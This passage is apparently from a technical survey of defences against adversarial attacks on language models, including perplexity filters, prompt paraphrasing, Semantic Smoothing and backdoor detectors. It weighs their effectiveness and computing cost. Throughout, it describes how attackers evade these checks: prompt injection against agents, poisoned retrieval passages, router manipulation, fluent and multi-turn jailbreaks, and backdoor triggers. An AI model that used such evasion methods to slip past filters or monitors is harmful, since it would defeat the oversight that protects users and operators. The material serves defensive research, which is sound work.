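The Beam Search result doesn't contradict the 75% detection rate on Gemini 1.5, because the detection rate covers all the texts that an attack produced, while the success rate is for the best one. If an attacker has 16 texts and each has an independent 25% chance of passing the filter, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. Producing a highly successful text against the undefended model cost less than $10, so an attacker could afford several. The change of model and the move from e-mails to invitations may also explain part of the difference.

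Beam Search and TAP succeeded less often when adapted to the filter. Google DeepMind suspects that the filter gave these attacks a poor search signal, as random synonyms can do to word-substitution attacks. An attacker who knows about the filter can still send the static text, so the higher success rate in each row (75%, 97.8% and 99.8%) is the realistic one.

The most effective defence in this test used a separate model to check whether Gemini's next action made sense given the user's request, without reading the planted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 3% of the time. It would work less well if the attacker's goal were close to the user's request, such as forwarding e-mails to a different address.

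### Plain instructions have ordinary perplexity

An injected instruction doesn't need an optimised string to work. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, planted readable instructions in material such as e-mails and product reviews. Without a defence, they succeeded in 56% of 100 test cases against an agent built on Vicuna and in 9% against one built on Llama 3. (An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send e-mails or make payments.)

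The perplexity filter detected none of these attacks because Zhan and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the texts containing the plain instructions, so that it would flag only added strings. They then gave the attacker full access to the agent and the filter, and used a tool that adds a readable string to the instruction. The filter detected 1% of the resulting texts, and the attack succeeded more than half the time against both agents. A lower threshold might have caught more, but they did not measure how any of the defences affected harmless documents.

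### Ranking planted passages against genuine ones

A related attack targets systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Such a system retrieves the passages closest to the question, often five, and gives them to a language model along with the question. The attacker adds a passage that the system will retrieve and that spoils the answer.

Studies of filters on such passages often report the AUC, which doesn't depend on any particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose three planted passages score 10, 12 and 14, and three genuine ones score 9, 13 and 20. There are nine pairs, and the planted passage scores higher in four of them, so the AUC is 4/9, or 0.44. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. (The name stands for "area under the curve",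 the curve being the detection rate plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

When the planted text is gibberish, the filter ranks passages well. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, used an attack that can query the system and see its answers but takes no account of a filter. It searches for a string of tokens that makes the system decline to answer. In one test, it blocked 66% of the answers from Llama 2 and 39% of those from Vicuna. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine ones, and scored higher in about 95% of pairs. (The paper prints an AUC of 0.05, apparently because it counts the pairs the other way round.)

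In the newer attack, from *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has the same access but uses a language model to write the passage. The passage is meant to produce a fluent but noncommittal answer, which users are less likely to notice than a refusal. With the search model used for the perplexity test and without a filter, the attack succeeded on 85% to 98% of questions, depending on the collection and the answering model. The attack was not optimised for low perplexity.

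Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 to score 236 to 275 planted passages and 477 to 495 genuine ones for each of three collections: Natural Questions (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and FiQA (personal finance and investment). The last column of the table is one minus the AUC.

| Collection | Average perplexity, genuine | Average perplexity, planted | AUC | Pairs in which the genuine passage scores higher |
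|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 | 24% |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 | 80% |

The last column also shows what share of genuine passages the filter rejects when it is strict enough to catch a planted one. A threshold just low enough to catch one HotpotQA attack also rejects 24% of genuine passages on average. If the system retrieves five genuine passages per question and each has a 24% chance of rejection, about three questions in four lose at least one. The system may still find the answer in the others, but this is a lot of genuine text to reject to catch one planted passage.

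The averages alone are misleading. On Natural Questions, the genuine passages average more than twice the perplexity of the planted ones, yet the AUC is slightly above 0.5. The standard deviation of 101 suggests that a few genuine passages with extremely high perplexity pull up the average, while about half of the genuine passages must score below a typical planted one. HotpotQA probably has a milder version of the same pattern, since the averages are almost equal but the planted passage scores higher in three quarters of pairs.

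### When the planted text is the more fluent

On FiQA, a filter that rejects high-perplexity passages has an AUC of 0.197, much worse than chance. In about 80% of pairs, Llama 2 assigns higher perplexity to the genuine financial passage than to the planted one. As the operator lowers the threshold, the filter therefore mostly rejects genuine passages first.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which produces unusually coherent, on-topic text. The genuine passages probably matter too, because FiQA draws on posts from an online investment forum, where people write informally and use abbreviations and numbers. Text from one language model also tends to have low perplexity under another.

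If the AUC is far below 0.5, an operator could reverse the rule and reject passages with unusually low perplexity. This would raise the AUC to 0.803 on FiQA but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA, which is worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues object that a reversed filter would penalise the most reliable genuine passages. Fluent passages aren't necessarily reliable, but the filter would certainly reject many well-written ones, including honest text written with a chatbot's help.

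The attacker can also change whether a filter should flag high or low perplexity. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a different attack, whose planted text initially had higher perplexity than genuine documents. After the attacker adapted the text, its perplexity was lower than that of genuine documents, and the attack remained as effective.

Attackers also defeated a perplexity filter for query routers, programs that send each question to a cheaper or a stronger language model, by adapting to it. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knew the router's parameters added strings to questions to get the stronger model. In one example, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered questions, with 3% false positives, but caught none after the attacker also optimised the strings for ordinary perplexity. The adapted strings still redirected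 51% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the cheaper model, depending on the router and the type of question.

### Why the genuine documents decide

Zhang and colleagues' planted passages had nearly the same average perplexity in all three collections, between 11.4 and 13.1. The perplexity of the genuine passages varied much more, both between and within collections. Differences in the genuine text therefore probably explain most of the gap between an AUC of 0.760 and one of 0.197.

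An operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, and the perplexities of genuine documents then determine the threshold. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is the perplexity that only one genuine document in a hundred exceeds. A small group of unusual documents can push it very high. Suppose that 95% of the e-mails in an inbox are ordinary letters with perplexities below 40, and the other 5% are automatic notices full of links and codes, with perplexities spread evenly between 100 and 600. The 1% rate allows a fifth of the notices to exceed the threshold, which is therefore 500. An unreadable attack with a perplexity of 290 would pass, although it would stand out in an inbox of only letters. A threshold of 40 would catch that attack but reject every notice.

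*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tries to account for such differences. It splits a passage into two chunks and compares their perplexities, on the theory that planted text is less even than genuine text. It takes its cut-offs from the range found in a reference sample, so they suit the collection if the sample is representative. This makes the false-positive rate easier to control, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks fall outside the range. A genuine e-mail that ends in a block of links is also uneven, and a planted passage written entirely by a language model may be even throughout.

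An operator could also set a separate threshold for each type of document, which in the example would be 40 for letters and nearly 600 for notices. But an attacker could put the unreadable string in something that looks like a notice. Readable attacks, with a perplexity of about 12, would pass as ordinary letters without this disguise. A threshold low enough to stop them would work only if almost all genuine mail had an even lower perplexity.

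## A 2026 audit of both defences on six open-weight models

A perplexity filter can only stop attacks it detects, and it has difficulty detecting readable ones. A defence that rewrites every prompt doesn't need to detect attacks. Rewriting defences for classifiers mostly replaced single words with synonyms, as in RS&V and SAFER, but chatbot defences can use a language model to reword the whole prompt. An August 2026 audit tested one defence of this kind and a perplexity filter against jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. Neither lowered the average success rate by more than two percentage points.

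### Paraphrasing the whole prompt

Jain and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2023, in which ChatGPT paraphrased each incoming prompt in at most 100 tokens and the chatbot received only the paraphrase. The attacker was static and had full access to Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Chatbot | Success with suffix | Success with suffix, after paraphrasing | Success of the plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
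| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

In most cases ChatGPT left out the gibberish, so the chatbot received a plainly worded harmful request, and its own safety training decided what happened next. Vicuna usually refuses such requests. Alpaca answers nearly all of them, so paraphrasing hardly helped. (It did a little better than the plain request because ChatGPT sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase.)

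Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna, which received that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

An attacker who knows the paraphraser can search for text that it will paraphrase into the attack. With full access to Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made it output all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They did not measure how often this works from start to finish, and they expected it to be harder if the paraphraser were secret.

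### Semantic Smoothing

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, combined rewriting with a vote. Chatbot replies can't be counted like a classifier's labels, since no two are worded alike, so the method needs a judge:

1. Make several copies of the prompt. The original tests used ten.
2. Have the chatbot rewrite each copy in one of seven ways: correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, replace verbs and nouns with synonyms, translate it into French, summarise it, paraphrase it, or reformat it.
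3. Have the chatbot answer every rewritten copy.
4. Have another language model judge whether each reply is a refusal.
5. Return a random reply from the majority group.

A small trained model chooses the rewrites. It learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks, and minor changes to spelling and tense for harmless prompts.

Ji and colleagues also tested each kind of rewrite alone. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. PAIR has a language model write and revise the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves a hand-written jailbreak. In the "queried" columns, the attack ran directly against the defended chatbot. The last column shows the share of answers to harmless prompts that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's answers.

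| Rewrites | GCG, static | PAIR, static | AutoDAN, static | PAIR, queried | AutoDAN, queried | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 86.9% |
| Synonyms only | 10% | 48% | 44% | 56% | 78% | 74.5% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 63.1% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 84.4% |

(The undefended rates differ between the static and queried tests, so the two sets of columns are only roughly comparable.)

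Synonym substitution alone stopped most of the gibberish suffixes but only about half of the readable static attacks. It reduced AutoDAN's success by only 12 points when AutoDAN could query the defence, possibly because AutoDAN also searches by swapping synonyms. The learned choice did much better and reduced answer quality only slightly. However, it was trained on other prompts from GCG and PAIR, so AutoDAN is the only attack here that was absent from its training data.

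### A hundred fluent jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tests such defences against attacks that contain no odd string. The auditors collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. Typical prompts give the chatbot a persona or set a request inside a story. They call such an attack semantic if it reads as fluent prose and has no short passage whose removal would stop it from working.

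The audit ran the prompts on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, on a local workstation with no other moderation. The attackers did not adapt to the defences. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

Before looking at the results, the auditors wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what they expected to see if that assumption was false. For the perplexity filter, they expected almost no detections at any threshold. For Semantic Smoothing, they expected attacks to succeed at least as often as with no defence, and the copies of any one prompt to be either nearly all safe or nearly all jailbroken.

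| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24.0% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 11.53% | 16.00% |

According to the audit, the perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records (600 conversations scored at five thresholds each). All 346 successful jailbreaks among them passed, a bypass rate of 100%, with an average of about 69 jailbreaks per threshold. With Semantic Smoothing, 192 of 1,200 conversations ended in a jailbreak.

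### When the rewrite keeps the attack

The auditors attribute Semantic Smoothing's results to a conflict between its two aims, disrupting attacks and preserving the meaning of honest users' prompts. Almost any rewording destroys a gibberish suffix, which depends on its exact tokens. But a role-play prompt works through what it asks the chatbot to imagine, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the role-play and the harmful request. The auditors add that a paraphrase may sometimes help the attacker by putting the request in words that safety training didn't cover.

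The argument is convincing for synonyms. Changing "pretend" to "imagine" leaves a role-play as it was. It is less convincing for summaries, because a fluent jailbreak has two parts, the harmful request and the setting that makes it seem acceptable. A rewrite that keeps the request and drops the setting turns the jailbreak into a plain request, which a well-trained chatbot refuses. Ji and colleagues expected summaries to do this, and summaries did cut PAIR's static success on Vicuna from 100% to 28%. (In the PAIR example they print, however, the summary still casts the chatbot as a character in a story.)

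Their study of gibberish suffixes complicates the explanation further. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, 83 of the paraphrases turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or for an answer in computer code. Much of the suffix's meaning to Vicuna therefore seems to have survived. Yet in the separate success test, GCG worked only 12% of the time against paraphrased copies, so keeping the meaning is evidently not always enough to keep the attack working.

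### What did the detector measure?

The audit gives the standard formula for perplexity, but its list of settings describes the filter as a "token-ratio detector" with a ten-token window and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The thresholds can hardly be perplexities, since even "This film is good" scores about 137 under GPT-2. A filter that rejected any window with a perplexity above 2 would flag nearly every prompt, but this one flagged none. The thresholds might be multiples of some baseline, but the audit does not define the ratio or name the language model used for scoring.

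According to another sentence, 803 further records "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without a signal above the threshold, which makes the result harder to interpret. If this means that they passed, it adds nothing. If the heuristic blocked them, the filter did act on more than a quarter of the records and might have caused the drop in Phi-4's rate from 24% to 11%.

The auditors also claim that no threshold could work because the attacks have lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt. They report no perplexities for either group and did not run the filter on harmless prompts.

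Fixing predictions in advance protects against explaining results after the fact, but a detector that can never flag anything would also confirm the prediction of no detections. Running the same code on a few GCG suffixes would have shown whether the detector worked, since any working perplexity filter flags those. It would also have helped check the Semantic Smoothing code, because a version that did nothing would also leave attack success at the undefended rate. The auditors used seven copies where Ji and colleagues used ten, and they don't say whether they trained a model to choose the rewrites. In the original static test on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 20% of the time when a trained model chose the rewrites and 44% when they were chosen at random.

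Even so, the audit's conclusion about perplexity filters is probably right. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which did use GPT-2's perplexities, missed every human-written jailbreak in its test set.

### Two models and a lot of noise

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. A defence can't improve on that, and any chance attack success would only make it look harmful. All 80 successful attacks without a defence were on Granite and Phi-4, so comparing averages effectively tests the defences on only two models.

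Semantic Smoothing's higher average may be due to chance. The rates of 13.33% and 16.00% are 80 of 600 conversations and 192 of 1,200. A chi-squared test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the defence had no effect. The increases on Phi-4 and Granite aren't individually significant either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the average runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about six. The audit therefore gives fair evidence that its version of Semantic Smoothing didn't help much against these prompts, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

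The filter column suggests that the noise is larger than this calculation allows for. If the detector never fired, that column shows undefended models and should match the first column apart from chance variation, but Phi-4's rate is 13 points lower and Gemma's is five points higher. Phi-4's unexplained fall is larger than its eight-point rise under Semantic Smoothing. With no prompt flagged, each conversation should also have the same outcome at all five thresholds, so the total number of jailbreaks should be a multiple of five, but it is 346. Either the replies or the judge's labels must have varied between thresholds, or some records are missing.

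The auditors conclude that, for single prompts, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, and their figures support this. Attack success ranged from 0% to 56% across the undefended models, while none of the five single-prompt defences they tested changed the average by more than 2.67 points. But when the auditors spread each attack over four messages, success against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% on single prompts to 75.7%, even with a monitor checking the conversation after every turn. They did not test the perplexity filter or Semantic Smoothing on those conversations.

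### Synonym replacement by itself

The audit reports one figure for all of Semantic Smoothing's rewrites together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of synonym replacement. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested synonym replacement alone in *JailbreakBench*, giving each word a 5% chance of being replaced. They also tested a filter that uses Llama 2's perplexity. All the attacks were static, and the benchmark has 100 harmful requests. PRS was the most successful attack in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

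| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, perplexity filter | Vicuna, synonyms | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, perplexity filter | GPT-4, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 22% | 34% | 30% | 24% |
| Hand-written template | 90% | 90% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRS | 89% | 88% | 2% | 78% | 70% | 5% |

The hand-written template is a persona prompt of the kind the audit collected. The perplexity filter had no effect on it, and because this filter clearly does measure perplexity, the result supports the audit's finding. But synonym replacement cut the template's success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 17%, even though changing one word in twenty should leave a persona intact. Chao and colleagues call the defence "surprisingly effective" but don't explain why it worked.

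The template, which was the most popular on a jailbreak-sharing site, may depend on its exact wording more than its fluent prose suggests. Or badly chosen synonyms may have garbled the prompts so that the chatbot no longer understood the request, in which case harmless prompts would suffer too. Chao and colleagues checked how often the defended chatbots refused harmless requests, but not how good the answers were. An attacker who could query the defence might also find a wording that still works after the swaps, as AutoDAN often did in Ji and colleagues' test. The result is still the best evidence that rewording can stop a fluent attack. However, GCG did better on GPT-4 with synonym substitution than without it, so the defence doesn't always help.

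Later tests of rewriting are no more consistent. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, had two small open-weight models paraphrase their own incoming prompts. The attacks were static and used role-play or disguised text, such as ciphers. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 and rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. With 20 prompts per model, the rise is a difference of two prompts. The fall is also doubtful, because the scoring rule counted refusals typed with a curly apostrophe as successes, a mistake that mostly affected Llama 3.1. Their "perplexity filter" left both success rates unchanged, but it doesn't use a language model either and instead scores features such as special characters and non-Latin letters.

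An attacker who can choose among several attacks succeeds much more often than a single attack does on average. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Semantic Smoothing on a model that accepts both text and images. Their attacker had no access to the model's parameters but could disguise each of 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, for example as formal logic, program code or text inside an image. With ten rewritten copies per prompt, a single disguise worked 22% of the time on average, but at least one of the eleven worked for 83% of the requests. That figure was 81% with five copies and 89% without the defence.

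## What each defence adds to the cost of a prediction

How much a defence increases computation depends on the method and on the size of the model it protects. Scoring a prompt with GPT-2 adds less than 0.1% to the computation of a large chatbot but more than doubles that of a small text classifier. Answering ten rewritten copies of the prompt multiplies the chatbot's computation more than tenfold.

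### Counting operations

A language model does most of its work by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes roughly

$$C \approx 2 \times P \times T$$

operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. The rule also covers writing. A chatbot runs once for each token it writes, so a 300-token reply takes about as many operations as reading 300 tokens.

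The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor at 100 tokens but substantial in very long texts. It also counts parameters that a model only looks up in a table, which make up about a fifth of BERT's 110 million, so a BERT pass takes somewhat less work than the formula gives. Some chatbots use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models $P$ counts only the parameters used. The multiples in the next two tables are estimates, precise enough to distinguish 2 from 26 but not 2.0 from 2.4.

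### A small classifier

A classifier with 110 million parameters needs about 22 billion operations for a 100-token text. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters and needs about 25 billion.

| Defence | Work for one 100-token text | Estimated computation (classifier alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym Encoding Method | look-ups, one classifier pass | 1 |
| Word-pair filter | look-ups, one classifier pass | 1 |
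| FGWS | two classifier passes | 2 |
| GPT-2 perplexity filter | one GPT-2 pass, one classifier pass | 2.1 |
| RS&V | 26 classifier passes | 26 |
| UMPS | about 50 GPT-2 passes, a few classifier passes | about 60 |
| ONION | 101 GPT-2 passes, one classifier pass | 114 |
| SAFER, with certificate | 5,000 classifier passes | 5,000 |
| MSDT | 9,900 BERT passes, one classifier pass | 9,800 |

UMPS tries to replace ten words, and its figure is based on an assumed five synonyms for each. The ONION figure is based on one word per token. If the 100 tokens make up only 75 words, ONION needs 76 passes and the multiple falls to about 86. *RAP* (2021) proposes a backdoor detector that needs two classifier passes. It counts ONION's passes in the same way and treats each as equal to a BERT prediction.

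ONION's computation grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text needs more passes and each pass covers more tokens. It takes about 24 times as much computation as the classifier for a 20-word sentence and nearly 260 times as much for a 228-word review. MSDT's computation grows even faster. For a 100-token text, it takes about twice as much computation as SAFER's certified vote but gives no guarantee.

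One pass can be enough for good detection. The one-pass backdoor detector of Chen and colleagues beat ONION in nearly all of their tests and caught more attacks than STRIP, an older detector that runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of each text.

Synonym look-up adds little computation if the defender finds the synonyms for the whole vocabulary in advance and stores them, because each look-up is then a single read from memory. Without stored results, finding the nearest neighbours of one word among 50,000 vectors of 300 numbers each takes about 30 million operations. For 100 words that makes 3 billion, or a seventh of a classifier pass. Even with stored synonyms, SAFER's 5,000 copies of a 100-word text require half a million random draws, which could take noticeable time in slow code.

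### A large chatbot

A chatbot with 70 billion parameters that reads a 100-token prompt and writes a 300-token reply needs about 56 trillion operations, 2,500 times as many as the classifier.

| Defence | Extra work for one prompt | Estimated computation (chatbot alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity filter | one GPT-2 pass | 1.0004 |
| Filter with a separate 7-billion-parameter model | one pass of that model | 1.03 |
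| ONION | 101 GPT-2 passes | 1.04 |
| One paraphrase by an equally large model | reading 100 tokens, writing 100 | 1.5 |
| Semantic Smoothing, seven copies | seven rewrites, six more replies | 10.5 |
| Semantic Smoothing, ten copies | ten rewrites, nine more replies | 15 |

ONION takes far more computation than the small classifier, but it adds only 4% here. The size of the scoring model also makes little difference, since replacing GPT-2 with a model more than 50 times as large still adds only 2.5%.

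Rewriting takes a lot of compute because the large model does it. The model must generate a full reply to each of the seven copies, and the rewriting adds half as much compute again. The table excludes the judge that sorts the replies into refusals and answers. If an equally large model read all seven replies in full, the multiple would rise from 10.5 to about 16. A seven-billion-parameter judge would add only 0.5.

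### Computation and delay

Total computation determines how much hardware and electricity a service needs. It can grow much more than the delay users notice, because a graphics processor can run many copies of a text at once. RS&V's 25 copies don't depend on one another, so on a processor with spare capacity they may take little longer than one. FGWS's two passes can also run together, since its edits depend only on word frequencies, not on the classifier's first answer. ONION can score all its deletions at once, but the classifier has to wait until ONION has decided which words to remove.

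A perplexity filter can score a prompt while the chatbot starts its reply, and the service can discard the reply if the filter flags the prompt. Semantic Smoothing has to rewrite the prompt, answer it and judge the replies in sequence. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and has no defence, the user sees the first words almost at once and the whole 300-token reply after six seconds. With Semantic Smoothing, a 100-token rewrite takes two seconds and the replies take another six. The user sees nothing until the judge has finished, after more than eight seconds, even if all the rewritten copies of the prompt are processed in parallel.

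### Measured running times

Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, timed several defences on single sentences from film reviews. One was their own, ADFAR, which alters only the inputs it flags. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* gives times for the 25,000 IMDB test reviews. *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for backdoors in chatbots, measured the delay on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using short questions and replies of at most 50 tokens. The table compares these measurements, and the FGWS timing by Zhu and colleagues, with estimates based on the number of passes.

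| Defence | Timed by | Texts | Measured time (no defence = 1) | Estimate from passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFAR | Bao and colleagues | film-review sentences | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| SAFER | Bao and colleagues | film-review sentences | 1.8 | one per copy |
| DISP | Bao and colleagues | film-review sentences | 2.5 | 3 |
| SAFER | Hoang and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 24 | one per copy |
| RanMASK | Hoang and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 23 | one per copy |
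| FGWS | Zhu and colleagues | news items | 8.8 | 2 |
| GPT-2 perplexity filter | *ConfGuard* | questions to a chatbot | 1.35 | under 1.02 |
| ONION | *ConfGuard* | questions to a chatbot | 2.0 | about 1.3 |

SAFER took less than twice as long as plain BERT in one test and 24 times as long in the other. The number of copies may have differed, but idle hardware probably explains much of the gap. In the first test, BERT took 15.7 milliseconds for a film-review sentence of about 20 words. By the formula, that requires about 4 billion operations, which the graphics card could in principle finish in a fraction of a millisecond. Most of the time must have been overhead, so extra copies could use idle capacity. In the IMDB test, BERT needed only 3 milliseconds per review, although the reviews were up to 256 tokens long. The processor was already busy, so each copy added nearly the full time of a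 prediction. A service with heavy traffic also keeps its processors busy, so the factor of 24 is the better estimate of the slowdown it would see.

Small differences in reported running times mean little. Hoang and colleagues report that AdvFooler, their own defence, increases the running time by 2.6%, from 75 seconds to 77. In another of their tables, AdvFooler takes 87 seconds for what appears to be the same task.

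FGWS took much longer than two passes should, probably because of its synonym look-ups. The chatbot timings are harder to explain. A GPT-2 pass should add less than 2% to the work of an eight-billion-parameter model, but the perplexity filter added 1.9 seconds to an average reply time of 5.4 seconds. ONION runs GPT-2 dozens of times and also seems to have needed a second chatbot reply to compare with the first. That second reply would account for nearly all of ONION's extra 5.5 seconds, leaving less time for dozens of GPT-2 passes than the perplexity filter spent on one. At least one of the two added times must therefore include something other than the computation itself.

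Both defences added delay, but neither was very effective. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the chatbot's training data with a rare-word trigger and had not adapted the attack to the defences. On the questions used for timing, the perplexity filter flagged 99% of triggered inputs but also 97% of clean ones. ONION missed 96% of the triggered inputs.

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* has more detailed timings for ONION on classifiers:

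| Texts | Average length | ONION | The paper's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 words | 0.99 s | 0.26 s |
| Tweets | 25 words | 1.26 s | 0.27 s |
| News items | 32 words | 1.86 s | 0.26 s |
| IMDB reviews | 228 words | 1.98 s | 0.47 s |

For the three kinds of short text, ONION took about 50 milliseconds per pass, so its time grew roughly in proportion to the number of words. For IMDB reviews it took less than 9 milliseconds per pass, even though each pass covered far more text. By the formula, an IMDB review needs over 100 times as much computation as a film-review sentence, but ONION took only twice as long, which may be because the passes for the long texts ran in batches. The rival defence needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, plus one pass through a separate detection model, and it was four to seven times as fast as ONION.

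*Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors of word-substitution attacks on a modest data-centre GPU. Computing the features for its own detector, EDIT, took an average of 0.085 seconds per text, compared with about 6 seconds for a method that examines how the classifier's scores vary from word to word and about 18 seconds for one that estimates each word's contribution by a more elaborate calculation. EDIT also detected more attacks in nearly every comparison. About 3% to 12% of the attacks, which were static, got past EDIT, depending on the classifier and the texts.

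### When perplexity comes free

A chatbot computes probabilities to write, so a perplexity filter may not need a separate model. Google DeepMind remarks that normal serving may produce the score without extra computation. That holds only if the same model scores and processes the text. A BERT classifier, for example, doesn't predict the next token, so a perplexity filter in front of it always needs another model. A company that rents a chatbot also needs a separate model unless the provider passes on the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

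The score may take a little extra work even for the chatbot's operator. To start a reply, a chatbot needs probabilities only for the token after the prompt, and serving software often skips the rest. Computing them for every prompt token means running the model's last layer 100 times. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that layer can have about a billion parameters, so the extra work is about 0.4% of the total. That is still eight times as much computation as a complete GPT-2 pass.

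Google DeepMind's filter scored the retrieved text alone, but during normal serving the chatbot processes that text after the system prompt and the conversation. This context changes the text's probabilities. For example, a booking number is more probable after a user's question about a flight. To reuse the probabilities computed during normal serving, an operator has to set the threshold on texts in their usual context. Scoring the retrieved text alone takes another pass over it.

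A similar problem arises because services often store the intermediate values for a document that many users ask about, so that the chatbot doesn't have to process it again. The probabilities are then no longer available for computing perplexity, but the service can store the perplexity score as well, which takes almost no space.

*ConfGuard*'s own detector uses the probabilities the chatbot already computes for its reply, instead of those for the prompt. It stops the chatbot after more than ten consecutive tokens with a probability above 99%, a sign that the chatbot may be reciting a planted answer. The detector added 0.4% to the delay and used no extra memory, whereas GPT-2 took up another 1.3 gigabytes. In the rare-word test, the detector caught every triggered input, with a false-positive rate of 7%.

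### Fewer copies and fewer altered inputs

Running RS&V with ten copies instead of 25 would more than halve the work, and it made little difference in the one test that varied the number of copies. With a plain majority vote between two labels, a service could also stop as soon as the result is settled. If the first 13 of 25 copies agree, the other 12 can't change the outcome. This avoids up to half the passes, but running the copies in stages adds delay. SAFER's certificate allows less of a reduction, because using fewer copies widens its margin of error.

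Replacing GPT-2 with a word-pair table as the scoring model halves the total computation when the defence protects a classifier, but saves only 0.04% when it protects a chatbot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also reduced computation by using their entropy detector to skip 42% of the calls to Llama Guard. If Llama Guard has seven billion parameters and the chatbot 70 billion, the saving equals about 1% of the chatbot's computation. It is hard to justify letting even a few more attacks through for such a small saving.

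ADFAR saves computation by altering only the inputs it flags. Bao and colleagues trained BERT to predict, in one pass, a text's label and whether the text is adversarial. If the text is flagged, ADFAR replaces up to 30% of its words with random common synonyms, starting with the rare words, and BERT classifies the new version. Otherwise, the first label stands. The detector's reported precision and recall suggest that it flagged about 9% of harmless film-review sentences, so ordinary traffic should need about 1.09 passes per text, which is close to the measured 1.15.

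Compared with altering every text, however, this selectivity protects clean accuracy and doesn't save computation. A defence that always makes one altered version can classify that version directly, in a single pass. Bao and colleagues tested both arrangements against TextFooler, which searched for swaps against the defended model but had not been redesigned to get past it:

| Arrangement | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
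|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| Every text altered | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| Only flagged texts altered | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Altering only the texts the detector flagged raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points on both datasets, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 14% to 24% on film reviews and from 9% to 20% on SST-2. Attacks that the detector misses reach the classifier unaltered. In a separate check, the detector missed 16% of adversarial film reviews and 10% of adversarial SST-2 texts.

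If the second step were a vote, running RS&V's 25 copies only for the 9% of texts flagged would reduce the average from 26 passes per text to about 3.3. An attacker could then succeed by beating either the detector or the vote.

### The cost of false alarms and wrong labels

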